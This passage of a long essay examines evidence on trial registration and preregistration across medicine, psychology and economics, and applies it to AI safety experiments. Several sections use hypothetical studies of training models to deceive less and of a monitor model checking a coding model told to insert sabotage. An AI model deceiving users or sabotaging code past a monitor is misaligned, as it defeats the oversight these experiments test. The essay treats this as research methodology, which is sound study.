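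The editors had no legal powers, but a team that ignored their rule could spend years on a trial and then find that none of the 11 journals would consider it. Boston University's *Historical Highlights of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2019) credits the rule with a dramatic increase in registrations. Hilda Bastian, in PLOS Blogs' *Study Preregistration and Avoiding the Methods Fetish/Demonization Trap*, describes registering at least minimal details of a trial as now essentially universal, although some teams still register late or report a different main outcome from the one they registered.

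The rule didn't oblige anyone to report results. ICMJE's 2007 review of the policy, *Update on Trials Registration*, suggested that researchers who hadn't published within 24 months of finishing data collection should post an abstract in the register. But it warned that editors might treat anything more detailed as prior publication, which gave researchers a reason not to post fuller results.

### The law that hardly anyone enforced

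Congress went further in 2007 by requiring sponsors to post results within a year of completing the main data collection. The requirement covers most trials of drugs and devices regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), apart from the earliest safety studies. *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (Gottfried, 2026) says sponsors must report how many participants entered and left the trial, who they were, the primary and secondary outcomes, and any harmful events. The Good Men Project cites an estimate that slightly less than a quarter of all trials fall under the law.

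The law took a decade to put into practice. The results database opened in 2008, but the government didn't issue detailed regulations until 2016. According to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an independent tracker from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, the law effectively came into force for trials due to report after January 2018.

Compliance with the law on reporting trial results is still poor. In an internal analysis, the FDA (2026) found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were highly likely to be covered by the law. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026) cites an independent estimate of 21.5%. TranspariMED, which campaigns for the release of trial results, blames the difference on a badly written law, because officials may have to search a trial's files to find out whether it is covered. The Good Men Project mentions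 another analysis in which as many as 59% of covered trials missed the deadline, which would include trials that reported late.

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for not correcting a violation within 30 days of a formal notice, and NIH can withhold grants. Yet in July 2026 the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of enforcement actions listed only eight notices, the earliest from April 2021, and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. In March it had also emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials with apparently missing results. The notices seem to work. After the first five, UAEM, a campaign group that has pressed the FDA to impose fines, said they had been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply.

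The two mandates probably differ largely because of who has to do the work. Authors submit their papers to a journal, and an editor can ask for a registration number. The FDA has to find the missing trial, establish that the law covers it, send a preliminary notice, review the case again, send a formal notice and wait 30 days. The agency told *Undark* magazine that it chose automated emails in March because reviewing cases one by one takes more resources.

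### Fifty-five heart trials

If registration stops researchers from choosing whichever outcome looks best, positive results should become rarer. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked for this change in trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of NIH. They searched for every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease in adults that the institute funded between 1970 and 2012, counting a trial as large if it cost more than $500,000 a year in direct funding. They found 55 published trials and recalculated each trial's main result in the same way.

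Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, 12 showed no significant effect and one showed harm. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) showed a benefit, 22 no significant effect and one harm. A difference this large in the proportion showing benefit would rarely arise by chance (p = .0005). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

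Kaplan and Irvin also checked what the later teams might have reported if they had been free to choose which outcome to emphasize. In 12 of the 25 trials, the treatment significantly improved some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If those 12 didn't include either of the two successes, 14 trials (56%) could have claimed a benefit, almost exactly the earlier rate. This comparison assumes that whenever another measure improved by chance, the earlier researchers presented it as their main result. Readers often couldn't have told whether they had, because seven of the 30 earlier papers didn't specify a primary outcome.

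Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the fall. All the trials in the sample after 2000 were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so no analysis of these 55 trials can separate the effect of registration from that of other changes at the time. Ordinary heart care improved, which makes it harder for an additional treatment to show a benefit. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. New guidelines also called for fuller reporting of trials.

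Some other explanations are less plausible. The later trials didn't face tougher comparisons, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin also doubt that researchers had run out of promising drugs, because regulators had already approved all the treatments after earlier trials. A change in what the trials measured seems more plausible. About 16 of the 30 earlier trials, but only about four of the 25 later ones, had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which a drug may improve without preventing heart attacks. But even among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the number showing a benefit fell from seven out of 14 to one out of 21.

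None of the 55 trials appeared between 1997 and 1999, so any cut-off in that gap gives the same result as 2000. But the gap also makes it impossible to say when the change happened, and dividing the trials more finely raises further doubts.

| Year of publication | Trials | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | 8 | 2 (25%) |
| 1985–1996 | 22 | 15 (68%) |
| 2000–2004 | 13 | 1 (8%) |
| 2005–2012 | 12 | 1 (8%) |

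The editors' rule can't explain the fall, because successes were already rare before it took effect in 2005. Even ClinicalTrials.gov may have opened too late to affect some trials. The institute had begun funding 18 of the 25 later trials before 2000, so those teams can't have registered at the start. They could still have committed to a primary outcome before seeing the results, but two of the trials appeared in 2000, at most ten months after the register opened.

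The registration theory also doesn't easily explain the top row of the table, since successes were fairly rare before 1985 too, when nobody registered trials. But eight trials are very few, and dividing the data this way after seeing the results is exploratory, which raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real pattern. The whole sample is also small. The 95% confidence intervals run from 37% to 75% for the earlier success rate and from 1% to 26% for the later one, so the fall may have been much smaller than it looks. The 25 later trials came from only 19 grants, so they are less independent than the count suggests.

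Later research leaves the question open. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) examined 120 very large trials and found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 (28%). This is well below the 57% in the early heart trials, which fits the suspicion that some of those successes were inflated. But the very large trials tended to give less favourable results than the smaller trials that preceded them, so size or better conduct could explain part of the difference.

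A 2026 study of fertility treatments, *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology*, suggests that something other than registration may explain a rise in trials without a significant main result. In 35 trials from four leading journals, the share without one rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, although all four journals had required registration throughout. The share with at least 700 participants rose from 20% to 83% over the same period. However, the 60% figure comes from only five trials, so a single different result would have made it 40% or 80%. A better test would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, but the teams that registered might simply be more careful.

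### What AI safety has and lacks

Registration made it possible to count missing results, whatever it did to the success rate. The FDA can say that 29.6% of trials lack results only because the register lists the trials. Nobody can produce the equivalent figure for tests of whether a training method reduces deception.

AI researchers already have public registers, such as the Open Science Framework, but few use them. Bastian points out that a register can't provide broad accountability where registration is rare, because readers can't infer anything from a missing entry. Readers also have to check the register for it to be useful, and most people who write systematic reviews of medical research don't search trial registers. In anaesthesiology, only 12% of reviews included such a search.

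Most of all, AI safety lacks a gatekeeper. The medical editors acted together so that authors couldn't just publish elsewhere, and the leading machine learning conferences could do the same by agreeing to the mandate that Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams propose. University researchers who need those publications for their careers would probably comply, but a company could still announce that its model is safe in a paper on its own website. Drug companies can publish their own results too, but they can't sell a new drug until a regulator has approved it, while AI developers generally need no comparable approval to release a model.

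AI safety researchers can name a primary outcome, as in the invented registration for the deception experiment, but they have no outcome as widely accepted as death or a heart attack. A short entry like those in medical trial registers would also leave many choices open. Bastian thinks the minimal information in these registers does little to prevent questionable research practices, even in medicine, and Vaccaro's list of 31 choices suggests that an AI experiment needs a much more detailed plan.

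The high cost of medical trials may be the hardest condition to reproduce in AI safety research. The Women's Health Study, one of the heart trials, tested aspirin and vitamin E and took 14 years from first funding to publication. No team could run 20 trials like that and register only the one that worked. Once the models were trained, the 480 conversations in the deception experiment would cost less than $10, at two cents each. Even a strict gatekeeper would have trouble detecting that a team had run them all the week before registering.

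Some AI safety experiments are more like clinical trials, though. A company might train a large model twice, with and without a safety method, or recruit several hundred people to test whether a chatbot helps them plan something dangerous. These experiments need budgets, staff and sometimes ethical approval, so it would be hard to run several in secret. A funder or an ethics committee could require registration before the work began, as the journals did with trials.

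## What preregistration changed in psychology and economics

In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals to find out how serious the field's replication problem was. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, compared with only 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were on average half as large.

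*Credibility in Social and Personality Psychology* argues that nobody can interpret the 36% replication rate without a model of how many hypotheses were true to begin with and how likely the studies were to detect a real effect, so the other 64% of the findings were not necessarily false. Suppose half of the hypotheses were true, journals published only results significant at the 5% level, and every study, including the replications, had 40% power. Out of 100 hypotheses, 20 true ones and about 2.5 false ones would reach significance, so 89% of the published findings would be true, but only 36% of them would replicate. If the replications had 80% power instead, a 36% replication rate would mean that only about 41% of the published findings were true.

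A larger project has since retested 274 claims from psychology, economics and neighbouring fields. In results published in 2026, 151 of the claims (55%) replicated, though the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the retests. Such projects measure how often claims fail to replicate, but they can't show whether registration would have prevented the failures. To study that, researchers have compared registered studies with ordinary ones.

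### 44% against 96%

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis 96% of the time, and the registered reports 44%.

The 96% success rate in ordinary papers is harder to believe than the 44% rate in registered reports. Even if psychologists tested only true hypotheses, studies with 80% power would succeed only 80% of the time, and many of their studies have less power. Some selection must therefore have taken place in the ordinary papers, whatever the reason for the low rate in the registered reports.

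A low success rate doesn't make registered reports good research, though, since a careless experiment can also find nothing. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how Soderberg and colleagues (2021) compared quality by asking 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers, paired by topic. In half of the pairs, the two papers also shared a lead author or a journal. The reviewers scored 19 qualities, eight of them before they knew the results, so an exciting finding couldn't influence those eight scores. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and overall quality, about the same for novelty and creativity, and no lower on any of the 19 qualities.

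The Center for Open Science's *Initial Evidence that Registered Reports are Associated with Greater Research Rigor* (2021) describes this as an observational study. The Center promotes the format, and Brian Nosek, one of preregistration's best-known advocates, was among the authors. This doesn't make the ratings wrong, but a comparison by people with less at stake would be useful.

O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology, health and related subjects with two ordinary papers. The registered reports again supported fewer of their hypotheses, and their authors were more likely to follow open research practices. O'Mahony also searched 12 papers of each kind for signs of HARKing and found some in the ordinary papers but none in the registered reports. This sample is very small, and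 O'Mahony calls for a replication.

### Preregistration without the journal's promise

Registered reports combine a plan with early review and a promise of publication, so none of these comparisons can show what a plan achieves by itself. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) excluded registered reports to try to isolate the plan's effect.

One study compared 193 preregistered psychology studies that had earned a journal badge or a $1,000 prize for preregistration with 193 that weren't preregistered. Each match was the first study in a list of related papers that came out in the same year, reported new quantitative data and didn't mention registration. The researchers predicted fewer positive results in the preregistered studies, but the rates were 69% for preregistered studies and 68% for the others. (The paper's discussion section swaps the two figures,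 which makes no practical difference.) Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but chance could explain that (p = .175).

The preregistered studies seemed better planned. Their authors used a power analysis to choose the sample size in 55% of cases, compared with 23% for the others, and the median sample was 216 people instead of 116. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives, but van den Akker and colleagues still found no difference in the success rate after adjusting for sample size.

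They conclude that they have no convincing evidence that preregistration prevents p-hacking or HARKing, which is fair, but they don't have strong evidence that it fails to, either. If the rate for ordinary papers is 68%, their 99% confidence interval allows a rate for preregistered studies between about 55% and 79%. They also had to count results differently in the two groups. In preregistered studies, they took the first result that matched each registered hypothesis. Ordinary papers seldom state their hypotheses so clearly, so they counted every result in them except checks and those labelled as exploratory. Many of these were probably minor results that nobody had much reason to p-hack.

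Two earlier comparisons, one by Toth and colleagues and one in Schäfer and Schwarz's *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* (2019), grouped registered reports with other preregistered studies. The table lists them alongside the comparisons that separated the two.

| Comparison | Registered group | What the researchers counted | Positive, registered | Positive, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
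| Scheel, Schijen and Lakens | Registered reports only | First hypothesis, including partial support | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | Every formally stated hypothesis | 48% | Over 60% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | First result on the main question | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistered only | Registered hypotheses, or nearly all results in ordinary papers | 69% | 68% |

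The gap between the ordinary and registered rates is widest where every study was a registered report and disappears where none was. That would make sense if the journal's promise to publish and the review before data collection caused most of the gap. But the counting method also changes from row to row, and the ordinary rate varies even more than the registered one.

Plain preregistration looks more effective when judged by effect sizes. Schäfer and Schwarz found an average correlation of 0.22 in 73 preregistered studies and 0.18 in 16 registered reports, a difference that chance could easily produce. The median was 0.16 for the two kinds together and 0.36 for ordinary papers. However, Schäfer and Schwarz drew the ordinary papers from across psychology without matching them by topic, so the preregistered studies may just have been on topics with smaller effects.

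A plan also limits researchers only if they follow it. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an analysis in which only 15 of 92 published papers fully matched their registrations.

### Economists who registered without a plan

Economists use "preregistered" more loosely than psychologists. The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic details of a trial, and about half of researchers also attach an analysis plan, which is optional. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) could therefore study registration and analysis plans separately. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. For 83 of the papers, researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and 44 of those registrations included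 an analysis plan.

One of their methods, the caliper test, uses only results close to the threshold for significance, which at the 5% level is 1.96 standard errors from zero. About as many results should fall just above the threshold as just below it. A surplus just above it suggests that researchers pushed results over the threshold or that journals chose results that had crossed it, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

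Registration alone made almost no difference. Among results between 1.46 and 2.46 standard errors from zero, those from registered trials were two percentage points less likely to be statistically significant, a difference well within chance (p = .449). Using another method, Brodeur and colleagues estimated that significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones for registered trials, and 1.67 times as likely for the rest.

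Analysis plans looked more useful than registration alone. Among registered trials, results near the significance threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the researchers had attached a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as non-significant ones in trials with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely in registered trials without one.

This finding is weaker than it sounds. In the caliper test, trials with a plan did better than registered trials without one, but they weren't clearly better than unregistered trials. Part of the difference may therefore come from a problem with the group that registered without a plan. Some of those researchers may have wanted the credit for registering without the constraint. The difference also disappeared at the 10% significance threshold. Brodeur and colleagues only looked at plans separately after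 other researchers suggested it, and they label that analysis exploratory.

They also found less p-hacking in these trials than earlier work had found in other kinds of economic research, so registration had less to prevent. They cite a similarly discouraging result from medicine, an unpublished 2015 study that found no change in published p-values near the thresholds after medical journals began to require registration.

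An AI company that registers only the claim that its training lowers deception is like the economists who registered without a plan, and its result deserves no more credit than an unregistered one. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the pattern they found among researchers who chose to write plans may not hold once journals or funders require them, so even a detailed plan might then be worth less.

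### Why registered studies might succeed less often

The obvious reading of Scheel, Schijen and Lakens's 44% is that registered reports contain fewer false positives. But researchers may also use the format for riskier hypotheses. Let t be the share of hypotheses that are true. With 80% power and no p-hacking or selective publication,

$$\text{share of positive results} = 0.8t + 0.05(1-t)$$

If 52% of the hypotheses in registered reports are true, the formula predicts positive results in 44% of them. If researchers save their safer ideas for ordinary papers, and 90% of those are true, it predicts 72.5% for ordinary papers. Differences in risk could therefore produce a gap of 28.5 percentage points between two groups of honest researchers, but they couldn't raise the rate in ordinary papers to 96%.

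Researchers who expect spectacular results may avoid registered reports because some of the most prestigious journals don't offer them. Anne Scheel made this point at a Royal Society workshop in 2024, according to PLOS Blogs. In-principle acceptance benefits researchers if their results turn out to be dull, but with a spectacular result they might have done better at a famous journal.

Replications often fail because the original finding was a fluke, but a higher share of replications among registered reports doesn't seem to explain the 44%. Syed and Frankenhuis note that the gap was about as large for original research as for replications. The share of replications could matter more in other comparisons. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* examines 515 studies that looked for links between brain measures and psychological variables. Of the 26 that mentioned a preregistration, 21 (81%) reported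 at least one significant link, compared with 97% of the rest. Three of the 26 were replications, while none of the other 489 were. If those three were among the five that reported no significant link, the rate for new research with a preregistration would be 21 out of 23, or 91%, and chance could easily account for the remaining gap.

Van den Akker and colleagues suggest that researchers who preregister may also be more junior or more conscientious than those who don't. O'Mahony found few differences in seniority, nationality and similar characteristics between researchers who published registered reports and those who published ordinary papers, but conscientiousness is harder to check. A careful researcher might p-hack less with or without a plan, so less p-hacking in preregistered studies could reflect the researchers' habits rather than their plans.

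Parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers, is a useful check because most scientists think its hypotheses are all false. If they are right, t is zero in every group, and about 5% of honest tests should be significant regardless of how risky the hypotheses are or how many studies are replications. *Registered reports* compares 25 early registered reports from parapsychology with 35 ordinary papers from the same field. In the registered reports, 11 of 131 tests (8.4%) were significant, which is statistically compatible with 5%. In the ordinary papers, 66 of 232 tests (28.4%) were significant.

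Assuming telepathy isn't real, this is probably the best evidence that the format reduces false positives. It doesn't rule out a difference between authors, since those who submitted their plans for review may have run tighter experiments, with fewer ways for a participant to learn the answer by ordinary means.

### What a randomised test would need

Separating the effect of registration from the habits of people who choose it requires assigning it at random. If every team writes a full plan before assignment, the control group will already have done most of the work of preregistering, and the trial will understate the benefit. But teams assigned before they have chosen their hypotheses may pick riskier ones if they know a journal will publish their results whatever they find. A reasonable compromise would be to recruit teams that have a question and a short summary, and are willing to take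 either route.

The organisers would then have to follow every study, including those that never became papers, because publication bias would otherwise distort the control group's results. They would also need one rule for deciding whether a result was positive, and judges who didn't know which route each team had taken. About ten studies in each group would be enough to detect a gap as large as 96% against 44%, but detecting a fall from 65% to 55% would take about 370 in each. It seems safer to plan for the smaller gap, since Hilda Bastian reports that Fiona Fidler said at the same workshop that changes in editorial policy usually have trivial effects on research quality.

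In *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, Nosek and colleagues (2022) proposed working with journals to run a randomised trial of registered reports. According to HigherGov, a database of American government awards, the resulting grant to the Center for Open Science has grown from $207,784 to $750,000. All the comparisons above are observational, so such a trial could resolve much of the uncertainty about the effects of registered reports. It couldn't show what preregistration does by itself, though, unless it included a third group that registered its plans without a promise of publication.

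AI safety researchers could run a cheaper trial, because they can deliberately create what parapsychology seems to have by accident, a situation with no real effect to find. An organiser would give each team two copies of a language model and ask whether one had been trained to deceive less. All teams would know that their copies might be identical, and for some teams they would be. Half of the teams, chosen at random, would have to register a detailed plan before running anything. Any reported difference between identical copies would be a false positive. If the false positive rate was 30% without a plan and 5% with one, about 35 teams with identical copies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. The remaining teams would get copies that really differed, to check whether registration reduced false positives only by making researchers miss real effects.

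## Outcome switching, vague plans and registration after the fact

Preregistered studies in psychology may resemble unregistered ones partly because many of the plans didn't constrain the researchers. A team can report a different measure from the one it registered, write a plan so loose that almost any analysis fits it, or write the plan after seeing the results. Readers still see a link to a registration and may trust the paper more than they should.

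### Switching the outcome

Suppose the deception team registers one primary outcome, the share of conversations in which the model deceives its user. It also records how serious each lie was, how early it came, how long the model kept it up, how confident it sounded, and whether it confessed when challenged. If the training does nothing and the six measures are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement. If the team quietly reports whichever measure improved as its main result, its false-positive rate rises from 5% to 26%. With the same 20% prior and 80% power as before, a reader who knew about the switch should put the probability that the method works at about 49% instead of 80%.

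Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues (2009), in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials*, looked for outcome switching in 323 trials from cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology. Only 147 of the trials had a clear primary outcome registered before they ended. In 46 of those (31%), the published outcomes differed from the registered ones. Mathieu and colleagues could assess the effect of the change in 23 trials, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

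Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, cite a review of 27 such comparisons in which the median share of trials with a changed primary outcome was also 31%. They wanted to know what journals would do when somebody pointed the changes out. They took every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, 67 in all, and compared each paper with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. The papers omitted 386 planned outcomes, 19 of them primary, and contained 365 new ones that the researchers hadn't declared as new. (An earlier tally, which *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites, has 354 missing and 357 added.)

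Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the paper disclosed it. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had undisclosed changes, and the researchers wrote to the journal about each one.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported as primary | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
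| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 25% (one of four) | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter from the COMPare team. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* both cited a lack of space for reporting all the planned outcomes, although their papers included 116 new outcomes that had not been declared. The *New England Journal* also replied that any interested reader could compare a paper with its registration, which had taken the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial.

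Editors at *Annals* objected that nobody can design a perfect trial in advance, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but Goldacre and colleagues were only asking authors to declare their changes. The editors' better argument was that they had rechecked some of the papers and found nothing that would alter the conclusions. COMPare didn't measure how much each discrepancy mattered, so 87% isn't the share of trials that misled anyone, and many of the missing secondary outcomes were probably unimportant.

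*The Lancet* and the *New England Journal* had helped make registration compulsory ten years earlier, but compulsory registration doesn't ensure that papers match their plans. A machine learning conference with the same rule would need somebody to compare every registered paper with its plan, because authors would soon notice if nobody did.

### Plans that allow everything

If a plan leaves every choice open, a team can make any choice without departing from it. Marjan Bakker and colleagues, in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored 105 registrations on how well they restricted 29 researcher degrees of freedom. A plan got 0 for a choice it left open, 1 for a partial restriction, 2 if it settled the choice precisely, and 3 if it also explicitly ruled out the alternatives. Of the plans, 53 used a loose format with little guidance and 52 used a template with 26 detailed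 questions. The median score was 0.57 for the loose format and 0.81 for the template, and the highest-scoring plan averaged 1.47.

The template helped most where it asked for something specific. On the criteria for drawing a conclusion, such as the significance threshold, plans averaged 1.08 with the template and 0.17 without it. But more than half of the template plans still had no rule for outliers. The scale is harsh. All 105 plans scored zero on one point because they didn't promise to leave out other outcomes, though a researcher who names one primary outcome presumably intends to use only that one. Researchers also chose their own format, and the more careful ones may have preferred the longer form.

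Two people who read the same plan agreed only 14% of the time on how many hypotheses it contained. This is perhaps the most worrying figure, because nobody can count a team's failed predictions without knowing how many it made.

The table shows a vague plan and a precise plan for testing one safety hypothesis. A company uses one AI model, the monitor, to check the work of another model that writes code. The company thinks the monitor will catch more sabotage if it can also read the reasoning that the coding model writes out before acting.

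| | Vague plan | Precise plan |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Access to the model's reasoning will improve the detection of sabotage | The monitor will flag a larger share of sabotaged tasks when it sees reasoning and actions than when it sees actions alone |
| Sabotage | Harmful or suspicious behaviour | The code passes the visible tests but fails a hidden test for the flaw that the researchers told the model to insert |
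| Primary outcome | Monitor performance | Share of 300 sabotaged tasks flagged. Beforehand, the team sets each version's alarm threshold so that it flags 1% of 1,000 separate honest tasks |
| Failed responses | Exclude invalid responses | Retry once, then count as not flagged. No other exclusions |
| Test | Compare the two conditions statistically | One-sided McNemar test, which compares two sets of verdicts on the same tasks, after all 300 are complete. The claim passes if p < 0.05 |
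| Other measures | No entry | Exploratory. None can replace the primary outcome |

If the team can think of three measures of performance, two definitions of sabotage and two definitions of an invalid response, the vague plan allows 12 analyses. The team could run them all, report the best, and truthfully claim to have followed its registration.

Comparisons of papers with their plans tend to make vague plans look better than they are. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. They set aside 11 of the 38 plans, four because they couldn't reliably find the final version and seven because the plans lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis. They gave the remaining plans the benefit of the doubt wherever the wording was loose.

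Of the 27 studies left, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 each contained at least one deviation that the authors hadn't fully disclosed. The undisclosed changes most often concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding participants (12).

Some of these were trivial. Several authors hadn't mentioned removing duplicate internet addresses, because they regarded this as standard practice. Others had changed an analysis because a reviewer suggested it. Claesen and colleagues say their findings aren't evidence of p-hacking. The sample is also small and comes from the first years of preregistration in psychology. But in most of these studies, a reader who trusted the badge would have been wrong about what the authors had planned.

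### Changing a plan openly

Some of the same papers show how to depart from a plan properly. One team meant to stop at 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and reported the error. Another had registered a rule for excluding people who failed a check, but also dropped four who clearly hadn't followed the instructions. It told readers that the second exclusion wasn't in the plan and that putting the four back changed none of the results. Goldacre and colleagues also followed their own rule by declaring two outcomes they had added to COMPare at the end.

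In the monitoring experiment, suppose the monitor flags 180 of the 300 sabotaged tasks (60%) from the actions alone, and 186 (62%) when it also sees the reasoning. The team is disappointed, looks through the responses, and finds that a length limit cut off 40 of the monitor's answers in the second condition. Under the registered rule, those 40 count as not flagged. The team raises the limit and reruns those 40, and the monitor now flags 213 tasks (71%).

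The repair is justified, because the length limit has nothing to do with whether reasoning helps. A good paper would report both the 62% and the 71%, explain the fault, and say that the team found it after seeing the disappointing result. It would also say whether the team had checked the other condition for cut-off answers. If a paper gave only the 71%, readers would not know that the team might have looked for faults only in the condition it hoped would score higher.

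Disclosure lets readers decide how much to discount the result, but it doesn't bring the false-positive rate back to 5%, since the team might never have looked at the responses if the first comparison had come out well. In this example most readers would probably accept the higher figure, but they would be right to hesitate if it depended on a fifth or sixth repair.

### Plans written afterwards

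When a team registers a study after seeing the results, the paper and the plan can match perfectly. The deception team could try all six of its measures, register whichever one improved, and report exactly what it had registered. The false-positive rate would again be 26%, and a reader could detect the problem only by checking whether the registration date came after the results.

Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials and found that researchers had registered 48 (15%) only after finishing them and had not registered another 89. Some of those trials probably began before the medical editors' rule took effect in 2005, so registration might well be better in a more recent sample. But their standard was lenient. A trial registered a week before it ended would have passed, although the editors required registration before the first patient enrolled.

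On ClinicalTrials.gov, a reader can compare the date when researchers first submitted an entry with the date when the trial started. Registering on time isn't enough, however, because researchers can edit the primary outcome later. The register keeps earlier versions of each entry, and when Goldacre and colleagues had no protocol, they looked there for the last version from before the trial began.

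Registration dates are harder to use in psychology. Claesen and colleagues had hoped to record whether each team registered its study during or after data collection, but found this wasn't feasible. Readers can learn little from a time stamp unless they also know when data collection began, so Claesen and colleagues recommend that authors report that date.

Registering late can be honest if researchers disclose it. Researchers who reanalyse an old survey can't register before the data exist, but they can register before they look at them. The American Psychological Association adds the letters DE, for "data exist", to the preregistration badge on such papers. An AI safety team could publish the date and time of its first test conversation next to the date of its plan, although outsiders often couldn't verify the timing.

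### A retraction over preregistration

An embarrassing failure of this kind involved a paper that recommended preregistration and was later retracted. Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues (2023), in *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, argued that rigorous methods make new findings much easier to replicate. The 17 authors included Leif Nelson, of the Beatles experiment, and Brian Nosek. According to a *Science* news report, *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*, the paper found that with large samples, preregistration and open methods, the replicability of 16 findings reached 86%, compared with 30% to 70% in some other analyses.

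The researchers wrote in the paper that they had preregistered the analyses. Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic, asked them where. According to *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), a week later they still couldn't tell him whether the analyses matched a preregistration. They thought the plan might be somewhere in the project's documents.

Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer then argued in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the team hadn't preregistered the analyses of replicability and hadn't originally set out to study replicability. The team had planned to test whether merely investigating an effect makes it shrink. If they are right, the team had switched the outcome of an entire research programme.

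The journal, *Nature Human Behaviour*, investigated for more than seven months and retracted the paper in September 2024. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) quotes the retraction notice, which lists missing preregistration, incomplete reporting and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hullman thought retraction was clearly right. She had criticised the paper on her blog before the journal asked her to review it for the investigation. She found only a handful of the registrations that the authors claimed for their pilot studies. She also found that the "original discoveries" were sometimes effects from the pilots and sometimes effects from the later confirmatory studies, so it was unclear what the 86% measured.

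The authors agreed to the retraction because they had wrongly described the overall study as preregistered, but they disputed the journal's other concerns. "We are embarrassed by our elementary errors," they wrote, in a response quoted by Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*. They also planned to submit a new version. In the comments on Hullman's post, one of the critics denied that this was an embarrassing mistake, saying the paper had obscured the study's original purpose and left out or played down results that didn't fit. The critic thought the editors had only left open the possibility of a different paper.

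Another commenter pointed out that huge numbers of published papers have similar faults and nobody retracts them. That is probably true, but it doesn't make this paper any better. Whether the authors made an honest mistake matters a great deal to their reputations, but readers who relied on the claim of preregistration were misinformed either way.

The case also shows that a team can preregister each of 16 experiments but leave the overall conclusion unregistered, by choosing afterwards how to combine the results and what to compare the total with. An AI company could register 16 safety tests, run them all properly, and then look for the summary score that makes its model seem safest.

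### Software that compares papers with plans

Reviewers of the retracted paper had complained that information on the pilot studies was missing. Malte Elson, one of those reviewers, has since helped build a tool for checking papers against their registrations. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) cite a survey in which only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. They hope more people will check registrations if it takes minutes instead of hours.

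A RegCheck user uploads the paper and the plan, or gives the trial's registry number, and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. RegCheck splits both documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which it uses to find the passages most relevant to each item. A language model then classifies each item as a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence, based on those passages. Handling each item separately makes a mistake about the hypotheses less likely to affect the verdict on the analysis. The user can click on the quotations behind each verdict to check them.

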